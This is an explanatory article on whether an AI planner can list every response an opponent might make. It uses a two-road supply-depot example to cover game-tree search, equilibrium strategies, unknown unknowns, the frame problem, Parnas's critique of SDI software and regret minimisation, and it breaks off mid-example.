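# Can an AI planner list every response an opponent might make? The limits of machine planning against an adversary

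## What a planner has to represent about its opponent

When a planner faces an opponent, the result of each choice depends partly on how the opponent responds. A person packing for a holiday has to guess at the weather, but what they pack doesn't affect it. A chess player or an army staff faces someone who can observe or guess their choice and then pick the most damaging response. Programs that play chess and poker plan against opponents in this way, and so does some of the software that military staffs use. All of them need a description of what the opponent can do, and the quality of the plan depends heavily on that description.

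The economist Thomas Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, borrowed game theory's distinction between games of skill, games of chance and games of strategy. In a game of strategy, each player's best choice depends on what the other players do. One of his examples is two drivers who both want to avoid a collision but each want to go first, so each has to consider what the other will do in order to choose well.

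### Moves, replies and outcomes

A planner starts from a state, which is a description of the situation at one moment. In noughts and crosses, the state is the marks on the grid and whose turn it is. Actions lead from one state to another, and the *action space* is the set of actions a planning model allows a player to take. In noughts and crosses, a player can choose from nine squares on the first turn and eight on the second. The game ends in an outcome, and the planner gives each outcome a value. The *game tree* is a branching diagram of every possible sequence of moves, down to the outcomes. After one move and one reply, the tree for noughts and crosses already has seventy-two branches.

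A planner can work backwards through the tree, valuing each move by the outcome after the opponent's best reply. A chess move that wins if the opponent makes a mistake but loses to the best reply therefore counts as a losing move. When the two sides' interests are directly opposed, leaving out one of the opponent's replies can make a plan look better than it is but never worse, because the planner is taking the worst case over an incomplete list.

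Besides the opponent's possible moves, the planner needs some idea of what the opponent knows and wants. Even if it lists every move, it will predict the wrong one if it mistakes the enemy's aims. Schelling built his theory on opponents who calculate their advantage from a consistent set of values, and he granted that the result might be a good approximation of real behaviour or a caricature of it. Real opponents may miscalculate, miss a message, or be committees whose members want different things. Schelling regarded pure conflict, in which the sides have no interests in common, as a special case, because most enemies share at least an interest in avoiding some mutual disaster.

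### A depot with two roads

Pure conflict is still the easiest case to reason about, so this section uses a small example of it. Wargamers call the planner's own side *Blue* and the opponent *Red*. In a modern wargame, according to Harvard Political Review's *Games Without Frontiers*, the two teams sit in separate rooms while a control cell enters their moves into a computer and tells them the results.

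Suppose Blue has a supply depot, two roads that lead to it, and one patrol. Red will attack by one of the roads and has to choose without seeing where the patrol is that night. An attack on the guarded road fails. If the road is unguarded, Blue loses 10 when the attack comes from the north and 6 when it comes from the south. Red gains whatever Blue loses, so this is a zero-sum game.

| Blue's loss | Red attacks from the north | Red attacks from the south |
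|---|---|---|
| Blue guards the north road | 0 | 6 |
| Blue guards the south road | 10 | 0 |

Each row is a *course of action* (COA), the military term for one candidate plan, and each column is a course of action for Red. If Blue guards the north every night, Red will learn to come from the south, and Blue will lose 6 each time. Guarding the south every night is worse, because the larger loss is in the north. The value of each row depends on how Red replies, and Blue can do better by switching between the two rows unpredictably, with the right odds.

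In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses each gesture at random a third of the time breaks even on average against any opponent. If both players do this, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, so this is an *equilibrium strategy*. In a two-player zero-sum game, such a strategy guarantees at least a certain average result, whatever the opponent does within the rules.

If a player picks rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, an opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter. With one point at stake each round, the opponent gains a quarter of a point per round on average. This is the player's *exploitability*, which is how much more a strategy loses than an equilibrium strategy does when the opponent replies perfectly. Equilibrium and exploitability both take the rules as given. A player who is guaranteed to break even on average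 within the rules has no such guarantee against an opponent who steals the stake.

### What "every response" could mean

Asking a planner to enumerate Red's responses sounds like one request, but people can mean quite different things by it.

Taken literally, listing every response means listing every physically possible act. Red could set out at two o'clock or a minute past, with three trucks or four, with headlights on or off, and each new detail multiplies the list. *Games and Simulations*, a technical report on military modelling, concludes that an analyst can examine only a very small sample of the possibilities, because there are so many parameters and one side controls only part of the course of events.

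A more reasonable request is for every meaningfully different option. This requires *abstraction*, which means grouping similar situations or moves so that a planner can treat them as one. The depot table does this by sorting every possible raid into two columns. Whether such a list is complete depends on the grouping. "North road, south road, or some other way" is logically complete, but "some other way" includes both arriving by boat and bribing a sentry, and it doesn't help Blue prepare for either.

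The request might instead be for every option that would change the plan. If the patrol stays on its road until dawn, Blue can ignore the difference between a raid at two and a raid at three. This list can be much shorter than a list of meaningfully different options, but it may also need distinctions that the other list lacks. Suppose the patrol changes over at six and leaves the road empty for five minutes. A raid at 6:02 then calls for a different plan from a raid at 5:55, and a model that groups raids by the hour may hide the difference. The list also depends on what Blue can do. An air attack that Blue can't stop may not belong on it until Blue has access to an anti-aircraft gun.

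A planner may be unable to list every physical act an opponent might take, though it may be able to list every option under a stated grouping. Whether it can list every option that would change the plan may depend on the plan.

### Known and unknown unknowns

Which road Red will take tonight is a *known unknown*, a question the planner has posed but cannot answer. Blue can list the possible answers, assign them probabilities and send out a scout. An *unknown unknown* is a possibility the planner has not thought of, so nobody has asked about it or sent a scout to check. Game theorists and logicians call this state *unawareness* and distinguish it from uncertainty. For example, someone who has forgotten that the house has a back door does not wonder whether it is locked.

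On the American Dialect Society's mailing list, Lighter (2011), in *unknown unknowns*, defined the phrase as an unknown that nobody has even thought of yet. Another member, David Barnhart, replied that what is unknown to one group may be known to another. This is the normal case against an opponent, since Red may already be planning a raid that Blue has never imagined.

People occasionally used the phrase "unknown unknowns" in the 1950s and early 1960s, including the biochemist Melvin Calvin in a 1962 commencement address, and it caught on in American defence procurement later in the 1960s. Lighter found a possible use in a 1950 social work journal, which he could not confirm, and a firm one in 1969 Senate hearings on the difficulty of fixing a production price before engineers had finished developing the product. In 1968, Lieutenant General William Bunker had sorted the technical problems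 of new weapons into known unknowns and unknown unknowns. By 1969 the term was common enough that people shortened it to "unk-unks". In procurement, the surprises were problems such as cost overruns, which nobody was choosing in order to catch the planner off guard.

US Secretary of Defense Donald Rumsfeld applied the distinction between known unknowns and unknown unknowns to adversaries at a press briefing in February 2002. A journalist had asked about reports of no direct link between Saddam Hussein's regime and terrorists seeking weapons of mass destruction. Rumsfeld writes in his memoir, *Known and Unknown*, that he first heard a version of the phrase in the late 1990s from William Graham, a former head of NASA, when they served together on a commission on ballistic missile threats. Members of the commission worried that some intelligence briefers were treating a lack of information about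 an activity as a sign that it was not happening. Their worry was fair, but a lack of information is not evidence of a threat either.

The remark drew a lot of mockery. The Plain English Campaign gave it a "Foot in Mouth" award in 2003, though the economist John Quiggin thought the point was valid despite the tortured language. Rumsfeld reports that by autumn 2010 a web search for "known unknown" returned more than 300,000 results, most of them linked to his name. His own example of an unknown unknown was the use of hijacked airliners as missiles on 11 September 2001.

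### Where a surprise can come from

Rumsfeld also credits Schelling's foreword to Roberta Wohlstetter's book on Pearl Harbor. The foreword describes a failure that the known/unknown pair does not capture very well. SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018) reproduces the passage in which Schelling observes that planners tend "to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". A contingency that nobody has considered seriously looks strange and therefore seems improbable, so planners continue to neglect it. Schelling thought the attack was not all that unlikely, given a Japanese decision for war.

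An *unexamined response* is an opponent's move that the model can represent but the planner never seriously considered. The attack on Pearl Harbor fits this definition, since American planners could represent everything involved, including the aircraft, the ships and the harbour. A queen sacrifice is another example when a chess player skips over it because such moves usually lose.

An *unlisted response* is a move that the planning model cannot represent. If Red leaves the roads and crosses the fields, the depot table has no column for that move, and further calculation with the table will not add one. Military simulations have the same limit. *Understanding Future Conflict Escalation Dynamics with Analytic Gaming* notes that computer models of Blue against Red can generate many outcomes, but only from response options that someone loaded beforehand.

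Unexamined and unlisted responses both differ from *hidden information*, which consists of facts that the opponent knows and the planner does not, but whose possible values the planner can list. An opponent's cards are the standard example. At the depot, it might be whether Red has one truck or two. Blue can handle hidden information by estimating odds and sending scouts. Finding an unexamined response requires a longer or less biased search through moves already in the model, while an unlisted response can be considered only if somebody changes the model.

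An unlisted response is missing from a model, but people may still know about it, so it is not necessarily an unknown unknown. The officer who drew up the depot table may know about the fields and have left them out to keep things simple. Conversely, a program's action space may contain a move that nobody on the staff has thought of. This difference between what the model contains and what people know matters most under *delegation*, which means letting a system's output take effect without a person making the decision again. A satnav's route is only advice, so a driver who can see that the road has flooded will ignore it. A car's automatic emergency brake acts by itself, so the driver has no chance to supply what the system lacks.

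Real cases can be hard to sort. The US Naval War College played through a war with Japan many times before 1941, and Admiral Chester Nimitz later said, according to an account from the Hoover Institution, that nothing in the war surprised him except kamikaze tactics. A wargame's rules could surely record a lost aircraft and a damaged ship, but Nimitz's remark does not show whether they let a player deliberately sacrifice the aircraft to damage the ship. The remark is also weak evidence for how thorough the games were, because it is the recollection of a man on the winning side.

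### Schelling's impossible list

Schelling returned to the problem in "The Role of War Games and Exercises", an essay in the 1987 book *Managing Nuclear Operations*. He wrote that a person cannot "draw up a list of the things that would never occur to him", however rigorous the analysis or heroic the imagination (quoted on the economics blog Conversable Economist). He called this an impossibility theorem. It is close to a tautology, since anything on the list would have occurred to its writer.

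He used it to argue for playing games against other people. He had been defending such games for decades. A Horse of Peas' *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007) recounts how, in 1964, he and two colleagues exchanged drafts on the games' strengths and weaknesses inside the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. In the 1987 essay he first grants that games motivate people, help them memorise the streets of Berlin, and let them criticise their own government while playing somebody else's. These ordinary advantages leave open whether a careful analyst working alone could, in principle, reach the same results. The impossibility theorem is meant to show that the analyst could not, because a second player can make a move that would never have occurred to the analyst.

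Conversable Economist instead uses Schelling's remark to defend structured economic models, arguing that even a simple supply-and-demand diagram makes people work through possible causes they might have missed. That seems right for unexamined responses, since a checklist can remind a planner of what it had overlooked. It is less convincing for unlisted responses, because the diagram contains only what its designer put there, and Schelling's own point was that games offer something solitary analysis cannot.

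Games can also be limited by what their players know. *Understanding Future Conflict Escalation Dynamics with Analytic Gaming* describes teams whose creativity is bounded "only by their understanding of foreign military doctrine and capabilities", which could still limit them considerably. Two officers from the same staff college may well share blind spots. Schelling's theorem concerns only what one person can list by thinking, so it leaves open whether some other procedure could produce a complete list. A program that steps through every legal chess move, for example, will list moves that would never have occurred to its programmer.

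## Whether a complete list of an opponent's moves can exist

The rules of chess determine which moves are legal, so a complete list of the opponent's replies to any move exists, and a short program can print it. The list of possible continuations after that is far longer. If each player has b choices at every turn and the game lasts d turns, counting both players', there are b^d lines of play. With thirty choices at each turn, ten turns give 30^10 lines, or about 590 trillion.

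Different sequences of moves often lead to the same position, so people who measure the size of games usually count positions instead. There can be far more possible games than positions. A 2×2 Go board has only 57 legal positions but allows 386,356,909,593 different games, even if players may never repeat a position.

### Lists too long to search

Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 positions. Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) worked through enough of them to show, in *Checkers Is Solved*, that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. Dozens of computers had worked on the problem almost continuously since 1989. One program started with positions that had a single piece on the board and worked backwards through all 39 trillion positions with ten pieces or fewer. Another searched forward from the opening until it reached positions whose result the first program had already computed.

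They did not have to visit every position, because proving that a player can avoid losing takes an answer to every reply the opponent could make but only one good move of the player's own each time. Alpha-beta search, a standard method in game programs, uses this to skip any line that provably can't affect the result. In the best case it examines about b^(d/2) positions instead of b^d, which cuts the 590 trillion lines above to about 24 million. The stored checkers proof has roughly 10^7 positions, each standing for a further search of about 10^7, so the whole proof covers about one in every five million of the game's positions.

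Schaeffer and colleagues call this "weakly" solving a game, which means finding the result and a strategy that achieves it from the starting position. Strongly solving it would mean computing the result of every position that can arise. The weak solution guarantees at least a draw against any opponent who obeys the rules, though it may not show how to win if the opponent blunders.

Chess and Go have many more positions. In *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 * 10^44*, the computer scientist John Tromp estimated the total for chess by sampling two million random positions and checking whether legal moves could produce each one. The Chessprogramming wiki's *John Tromp* gives an exact count of legal Go positions from January 2016, a number with 171 digits.

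| Game | What the figure counts | Size | Solved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | Positions | 10^14 | Yes |
| Checkers | Positions | 5 × 10^20 | Yes, weakly |
| Stratego | Piece configurations | More than 10^33 | No |
| Chess | Legal positions | About 4.8 × 10^44 | No |
| Go (19 × 19) | Legal positions | About 2.1 × 10^170 | No |

A complete list of chess positions exists in the sense that the rules determine whether any given position belongs on it, but the list is too long for anyone to read. A computer that checked a billion billion positions a second would need more than a billion times the age of the universe to get through them all.

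The Stratego figure measures hidden information instead. In this board wargame, each player arranges forty pieces in secret, and the opponent learns what a piece is only when it fights. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, compare the game's 10^33 configurations with the 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em poker. Even with that many configurations, a planner can still describe every arrangement the opponent might have chosen, and machines can play well. The same team's program beat the game's most decorated player by 15 wins to 1, with 4 draws.

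### When a full rulebook is not enough

Faster computers will shorten some of these searches, but theorists have proved that no method can solve every position in certain games efficiently. They study versions of chess and Go on boards of any size, because a fixed board has a fixed, if enormous, number of positions. In the early 1980s they proved that generalised chess and generalised Go, under the Japanese rule on recapturing stones, are both EXPTIME-complete. In the worst case, the time needed to work out who wins grows exponentially with the size of the board, whatever method the program uses. These results don't establish how hard chess is on the ordinary eight-by-eight board, and they don't rule out playing well without a proof of who wins.

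Churchill, Biderman and Herrick (2019) showed that a legal game of Magic: The Gathering, a trading card game, can contain a Turing machine. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to a table of rules. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every such machine, whether it will ever stop, a question known as the halting problem.

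The construction uses the game's creatures as the tape. A creature's type (Aetherborn, Basilisk and so on, eighteen in all) stands for a symbol, and its toughness shows how far it is from the position the machine is reading. Each turn, the rules force one player, Alice, to cast a spell. One spell weakens every creature, which kills only the creature at the reading position. Its death triggers another card, whose text the players altered earlier in the game so that, for example, a white Sliver appears whenever an Aetherborn dies. The new creature is the symbol the machine writes, and its colour determines whether the tape moves left or right. Alice wins if the machine stops, and the game is a draw under the rule on endless loops if it runs forever.

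Neither player has any choice by this point, so the complete list of replies has one entry at every turn. Even so, no general procedure can work out who wins. A planner could have a perfect list of the opponent's moves in such a game and still be unable to judge how good they are.

Churchill and colleagues also found that some positions appear to offer a player infinitely many moves, because some cards require the player to name a number. In one combination of cards, whoever names the bigger number wins immediately. They left open whether a real game could offer infinitely many meaningfully different moves, and they conjectured that no algorithm can check whether every move in Magic is legal. If they're right about legality, there may be no general procedure for listing even the moves in a single turn. A later paper, *Magic* (2020), describes a setup in which a player enters a whole number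 into the machine each turn, and the machine searches for a solution to an equation that contains those numbers. The choice of number seems to matter a good deal in that setup.

These are worst cases, since most games of Magic don't simulate a computer and casual players can usually see who is winning. The proof concerns every position the rules allow, so it doesn't show that any particular game is hard to predict. *Riftbound is Turing Complete* (2026) makes the same claim for a newer card game.

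### Uses that nobody has listed

Outside a game, no rulebook defines the moves an opponent can make. An opponent's truck can carry soldiers to the depot, but it can also block a road, ram the gate, or sit in a field with its lights on as a decoy while the raid comes from somewhere else. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, argue that nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance, and that this limits what any algorithm can do.

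The argument starts from *affordances*, the psychologist James Gibson's word for what an environment offers a creature, for good or ill. A step affords climbing, and a locked door prevents entry. What a thing affords depends on who is using it, what they want and what they can do. All of these change as the user acts, since trying something can open up new options or even suggest a new goal.

People use screwdrivers to tighten screws, but also to open paint tins, wedge doors and scrape putty off windows. The authors say that the number of such uses is indefinite, though not necessarily infinite. Kauffman argued in 1976 that there is no single correct way to divide a thing into parts, because the division depends on what we think the thing is doing. For example, someone who sees a car as transport will pick out the engine and the wheels, while someone who wants to fry eggs on it will care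 mainly about the hot engine block.

They then claim that one use of an object doesn't follow logically from another. An engine block drives a car, but it can also serve as the chassis of a tractor, hold wine bottles in its cylinders, weigh down papers or crack coconuts on a corner. Knowing that it makes a good paperweight doesn't help you work out that it can crack coconuts. The uses also have no natural order, so nobody can step through them as they could through the whole numbers.

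On their account, an algorithm works by deduction from a fixed stock of objects, properties and rules, which they call its ontology. A planning program could discover that the engine block opens coconuts only if somebody had given it the facts that the block has hard, sharp corners, that hitting a breakable thing on such a corner breaks it, and that coconuts are breakable. They compare a program's world to a box of LEGO bricks, which can make a vast number of structures, but only those that the way the bricks fit together allows. Once someone adds sticky tape and a knife, the old list of parts and connections no longer covers everything a person might build.

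In *The world is not a theorem*, Kauffman and Roli (2021) had already made the stronger claim that set theory can't apply to affordances, so no mathematical theory of them is possible. Jaeger (2023) describes algorithms as confined to a "small world" in which every problem is well defined.

This argument makes two claims. The first is that nobody can write a complete list of uses in advance. If that's true, it applies to Blue's staff officers as much as to Blue's computer. The second is that living things can find new uses and algorithms can't. Roli and colleagues argue that organisms maintain and repair themselves, so they have needs and therefore goals, while nothing matters to an algorithm. They conclude that artificial general intelligence is impossible with present methods.

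The second claim is much harder to defend. They consider the objection that machine-learning systems find patterns nobody programmed in, and reply that the designers still chose the variables, the training and the measure of success. They also say that if a robot's programming already contains the opportunity to use the engine block on coconuts, using it isn't a discovery. But a detailed physics simulation contains that opportunity even if nobody thought of it. If everything implicit in a program's starting point counts as already known, no discovery by a program could be evidence against the theory.

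*thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects to a related premise, that an AI system's actions don't come from the history of its internal organisation. It points out that a language model has gigabytes of trained weights, plus the text in its current context, and suggests that "history" here just means memory. The objection seems fair, although having a memory doesn't by itself show that a system can invent anything.

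Roli and colleagues concede that it may be impossible to tell a sophisticated algorithm from a true agent by observing it. They call this a serious objection but still think their account better explains how organisms behave. For a planner facing an opponent, the concession matters more than the explanation. Blue can plan without knowing whether anything matters to the program, but it needs to know whether the program will suggest a raid across the fields.

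### What an action model leaves out

Even for moves on the list, a planning model must include what each one changes and the conditions it needs to work. AI researchers found early on that both are hard to specify completely.

In 1969, John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the *frame problem*, which in its narrow form is the difficulty of stating everything that an action leaves unchanged. When the patrol moves to the north road, the depot stays where it is, the fuel stays in the tanks and the south road keeps its surface. To avoid listing all such facts, planning programs usually assume by default that whatever an action's description doesn't mention stays the same. This works well if the description mentions every effect that matters. But suppose the patrol leaves tyre tracks that Red can read. If the model has no entry for tracks, the default wrongly implies that Red has learned nothing,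 even though Blue's random switching between the roads no longer protects it.

Roli and colleagues use the same name for the broader problem of specifying what is relevant to a goal in a given situation. The default doesn't help with this problem because it applies only to facts already in the model.

The *qualification problem*, also McCarthy's term, is the difficulty of listing every condition an action needs in order to succeed. Turning the key starts a car unless the battery is flat, the tank is empty or a potato is blocking the exhaust pipe. In the depot table, Blue loses nothing when it guards the road that Red attacks, but this holds only if the patrol is awake, has ammunition and hasn't taken a bribe. Here too, programs can assume by default that an action will work unless there is evidence of an obstacle.

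When no opponent is involved, a planner can sensibly leave out unlikely conditions, such as a potato blocking a car's exhaust pipe, because they rarely occur. An opponent, however, has a reason to look for whichever condition the planner left out and bring it about. How often a failure happened in the past is then a poor guide to how often it will happen in future. The opponent can't exploit every omission, though, because it also overlooks some conditions and has limited resources.

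### Countermeasures the enemy has yet to choose

The software engineer David Parnas raised a version of this problem in June 1985, when he resigned from a panel advising the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's programme to defend against nuclear missiles. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985), he concluded that nobody could build trustworthy battle-management software. He had worked on real-time software for military aircraft for more than eight years and said he had no general objection to defence research.

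He first argues that programmers would have to build assumptions about the targets into any software that aims weapons, because those assumptions determine how it recognises targets, how often it samples the sensors and how it filters out noise. The Soviet Union could change its missiles and decoys, perhaps on the day of the attack. It could also attack the sensors and communication links, so the programmers could not know which parts of their own system would still be working. They could not even calculate the worst case, which they needed to guarantee that the computers would finish in time.

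Military programmers normally deal with surprises by testing and repairing their programs. Parnas mentions programmers flying out to Navy ships by helicopter, and debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers in Vietnam. A missile defence would get no realistic test before the war, and the war would be over before anyone could fix the program.

A mathematical proof can show that a program meets its specification, the written statement of what it should do, but if the specification leaves out a type of decoy, the program can meet it and still fail. Parnas didn't expect artificial intelligence to help either. Programmers extended the rule-based programs of the time by adding a rule whenever somebody found a case that the old ones missed, and he doubted that any human expert could reliably tell warheads from decoys in flight. His objection to rules doesn't apply directly to programs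 that learn from data, but those programs need examples, and the enemy has good reason to keep its best decoy out of the training set.

Parnas could put "decoy" on a list of Soviet options, but he couldn't describe the decoys specifically enough to program against them, because the Soviets could settle the details after the software was finished. "Decoy" on that list is much like "some other way" on a list of routes to the depot. This argument doesn't depend on a theory of life or meaning.

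The resignation exposed a dispute among computer scientists, according to a passage from the journal *Science* quoted in *Statement on SDI* (1985). Much depends on what counts as success. Reagan had asked for a defence that would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete", and Parnas argued that nobody could ever be confident of having achieved that. His case is weaker against a system that only has to stop some missiles, or make an attacker less sure of the result.

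### Counting movements and bytes

There is also a strong case that a complete list can exist. An opponent can act on the world only through physical movements, and on a computer network only by sending data. The number of possible movements and messages is finite once we fix a time limit and a level of precision.

Data is the clearest example. A byte has 256 possible values, so there are 256^n possible messages of n bytes. An ordinary computer can try all of the roughly 4.3 billion four-byte messages. At 1,500 bytes, the usual limit for the contents of one packet on an office network, there are about 10^3612 messages. A few lines of code can still define the whole list, which includes every attack that fits in one packet, even those nobody has invented yet.

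The same approach works for trucks. If a truck can go in any of eight directions each second, it has 8^300 possible routes over five minutes, or about 10^271, including some across the fields that the depot table left out. The LEGO example also looks weaker, because if a model represents the plastic as tiny cubes instead of bricks, cutting a brick in half is just another arrangement of cubes.

This way of listing moves also has practical uses. In a method called fuzzing, software testers feed a program huge numbers of random or slightly damaged inputs and watch for crashes. Fuzzing regularly finds flaws that nobody had in mind, without a catalogue of everything an attacker might do with a malformed file.

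So at this level a complete list exists, and the claim that nobody can state the possibilities in advance is false if "possibilities" means movements or messages. Roli and colleagues come close to granting this in their example of a robot that has to open a coconut. They say the robot might come to use the engine block only by blind luck, over an unknown length of time. They are objecting to how long the search would take, while allowing that the right movements are among those the robot can make.

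But the list doesn't include the effects of the moves. The effect of a message depends on the program that receives it, and the halting problem rules out any general method for predicting what programs will do. The effect of a bribe depends on the sentry. A list of movements includes every movement of Red's lips and hands during the offer, but a planner also needs some way to predict whether the sentry will accept.

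A list is also complete only for the channel it describes. A list of every possible network packet does not include an attacker cutting the cable or phoning an employee to ask for the password.

### Grouping moves by their effects

Arguably, a planner needs to list only the options that differ in effect, and there may be very few of those among the 10^271 routes.

A planner can sometimes deal with moves it hasn't thought of by using a fact that applies to all of them. For example, a light balloon used as a missile decoy follows the same path as a heavy warhead in space, but the air slows the balloon much more sharply when both reach the atmosphere. A defence that waits until then can discard light decoys of any shape, including shapes neither side has designed, but it has very little time left to shoot.

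Alpha-beta search does something similar in checkers when it drops a whole group of moves without examining each one. This is safe because the rules guarantee that no move in the group could change the result. In the missile case the guarantee comes from physics, and it covers only light objects that have to fall through the air, not a heavy decoy, an attack on the radar or a bomb that arrives by ship.

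Grouping by effect therefore works when the planner has a reliable reason to expect everything in a group to behave alike. Without one, it would have to examine the members to find out, which is the work grouping was meant to avoid. At the depot, only somebody who already knew about the patrol's changeover would see why raids just before and just after six belong in different groups.

The list of effects may also be incomplete. Blue's table records only what Blue loses in a raid. If Red contaminated the fuel without being seen and Blue's trucks broke down a week later, the table would show no loss.

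### Being able to express a move and thinking of it

Instead of a fixed table, a planner could use a general language such as English. It could then express "Red bribes the sentry", or any other move a person could describe, without needing a separate column for it. In principle, a program that writes plans in English has an enormous action space.

A language program can suggest a bribe even if nobody included bribery in the planner's model. This is a real gain, because many responses that were missing from the model become ones the program could consider but hasn't yet examined. The model may still have to be rebuilt before the program can work out what the bribe would do. For example, a simulator that has only roads and patrols can't represent a bribe that a language program passes to it.

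A planner can also fail to think of a move that it is able to express. Anyone could have described using a hijacked airliner as a missile in English long before September 2001, but that did not make any particular planner consider it. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 10^30 strings as long as "Red bribes the sentry". A program that printed them all would include the bribe, along with many other things that would never have occurred to Schelling. In that limited sense, it would produce the list he said was impossible. But somebody would still have to find the useful lines among the gibberish and recognise them as useful.

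A program that prints plausible sentences first would reach the bribe much sooner. But if it learned what is plausible from existing human writing, it may also leave the strangest moves until last, roughly as Schelling thought human planners did.

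## How game-playing programs plan without listing every reply

A list of every possible chess game would not, by itself, show a program which moves are good. Strong game programs examine only a tiny share of the possible lines of play. They differ mainly in how they choose which lines to skip, and in whether skipping them is guaranteed not to affect the choice of move.

### Looking ahead and stopping early

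*Minimax* is the oldest of these methods. The program starts with a position, the rules, and an evaluation function, a formula that scores positions, for example by counting each side's pieces. It looks a fixed number of moves ahead, scores the positions it reaches, and works backwards, taking the highest score at its own turns and the lowest at the opponent's. It then returns one move and the score that move leads to if both sides play the best moves according to the formula.

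Alpha-beta search chooses the same move as a full search to the same depth but examines fewer replies. Suppose the program has calculated that move A leaves it a pawn ahead after the opponent's best reply. It then tries move B, and the first reply it examines wins the program's knight for nothing. The opponent may have thirty other replies to B, some even worse for the program, but the program can drop B without examining them because this one already makes B worse than A.

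Unlike this kind of pruning, the depth limit can lead the program into mistakes. If the program stops searching just after its queen takes a pawn, the formula counts an extra pawn even if the opponent can take the queen on the next move. The recapture is an unexamined response, since the program could represent it but stopped one move short. Chess programs reduce this problem by searching further until no captures remain. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 with a search of this general kind.

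Go is harder to search this way, because a player often has more than two hundred legal moves and counting stones is a poor guide to who is winning. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, used *Monte Carlo tree search* guided by neural networks. A later, simpler version uses a single network that takes in a position, estimates who will win, and gives each legal move a probability that roughly reflects how promising it looks.

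The search builds its tree one position at a time. It starts from the current position and repeatedly follows the move with the highest value of

average result so far + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of times the search has visited the position, n is the number of times it has tried this move there, and c is a constant that controls how much the search explores. When the search reaches a position that isn't in the tree yet, it adds the position, runs the network on it, and includes the estimate in the averages for all the moves that led there. After hundreds or thousands of rounds, the program plays the move it has tried most often.

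The network's probabilities therefore strongly influence which replies the search examines. Suppose c is 1 and results run from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. After a thousand visits to a position, an untried reply with a probability of one in ten thousand has a bonus of only about 0.003, and it would take a million visits for the bonus to reach 0.1. The search may never try that reply, even if it wins. Alpha-beta can prove that the moves it prunes wouldn't change its result, while this method relies on the network's estimates. Programs using this method have beaten world champions, though people have still found ways to beat very strong Go programs.

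### The right odds for two roads

These searches look for a single best move, but the depot example doesn't have one, since Blue does better by switching roads at random. A little algebra gives the best probability of choosing each road.

Let p be the share of nights on which Blue guards the north road. If Red attacks from the north, it finds the road empty on the other nights, so Blue loses 10 × (1 − p) on average. If Red attacks from the south, Blue loses 6 × p. Guarding the north more often reduces the northern loss and increases the southern one, so Blue's worst case is smallest when the two are equal:

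10 × (1 − p) = 6 × p, so p = 10/16 = 62.5%

| Nights Blue guards the north | Average loss if Red attacks from the north | Average loss if Red attacks from the south |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 3 |
| 62.5% | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 75% | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| 100% | 0 | 6 |

Red can do the same calculation. If it attacks from the north 37.5% of the time, it gains 3.75 on average whatever Blue does. It uses the north road less often, even though a successful raid there does more damage, because Blue guards that road more.

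Blue can get this result without predicting anything about Red. Blue's average loss is 3.75 however Red chooses, even if Red has stolen a copy of Blue's calculation, as long as Red doesn't know where the patrol is that night.

However, the equilibrium strategy doesn't let Blue profit from Red's bad habits. If Red attacks from the south every night, Blue could lose nothing by guarding the south, but the equilibrium strategy keeps losing 3.75. If Blue always guarded the south, though, it would lose 10 as soon as Red switched roads, and Red may have been attacking from the south to lure the patrol there. In larger games, an equilibrium strategy profits from some of an opponent's mistakes, such as calling a bet in poker with a hand that can't win.

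The guarantee holds only if all of Red's moves are in the model. Blue's 3.75 is the worst result across two columns, so if Red can also cross the fields, Blue's average loss could be much higher. The numbers in the table also have to be right. If Blue really loses 20 in a successful raid from the north, and guards that road 62.5% of the time, its average loss is 7.5 when Red attacks from there. Finally, 3.75 is an average over many nights, and on any single night Blue loses 0, 6 or 10. The average may be a poor guide if one raid could destroy the depot for good.

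### More than two players

The guarantee also requires exactly two sides with directly opposed interests. Suppose three players each show heads or tails at the same time, and any player who differs from the other two pays each of them a point. Tossing a fair coin is an equilibrium strategy because if everyone does it, each player breaks even on average and nobody can gain by changing alone. But if two players start showing heads every time, with or without an agreement, a third who still tosses a coin will differ from them in half the rounds and lose an average of one point per round.

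Shared interests cause a different problem. When two cars meet on a narrow road, both drivers can keep left or both can keep right, and either is an equilibrium. If one keeps left and the other keeps right, they crash, although each is playing an equilibrium strategy. To avoid this, a driver has to predict what the other will do. If Schelling was right that most enemies share an interest in avoiding some disaster, many real conflicts will have this problem too.

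Programs can still do well in these games. Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego* mentions Pluribus, which extended the success of poker programs to tables of six, and Meta's Cicero, which ranked in the top 10% of an online league for Diplomacy, a board game about alliances. These results show how the programs did against particular people, but they don't establish a limit on how much other opponents could win from them.

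### Learning from regret

The depot table has four cells, while two-player limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes, has nearly 10^18 states. In *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues introduced *counterfactual regret minimisation*, a method that finds odds close to an equilibrium by playing both sides of a game many times.

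*Regret* is how much better a player would have done by choosing a different action. After each round, the program calculates the regret for every action and adds it to a running total. In the next round it chooses each action with a probability proportional to its total, ignoring actions whose totals are negative. If no total is positive, it gives every action the same chance.

At the depot, both sides start at 50–50. Against a 50–50 Red, guarding the north would lose 3 on average, guarding the south would lose 5, and Blue's own 50–50 mix loses 4. Blue's regret is therefore +1 for the north and −1 for the south, so it always guards the north in the second round. Red's regrets are the same, so in that round it always attacks from the north, where Blue is on guard, and gains nothing. Attacking from the south would have gained 6, so Red's total regrets become 1 for the north and 5 for the south,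 and in the third round it attacks from the south five times out of six.

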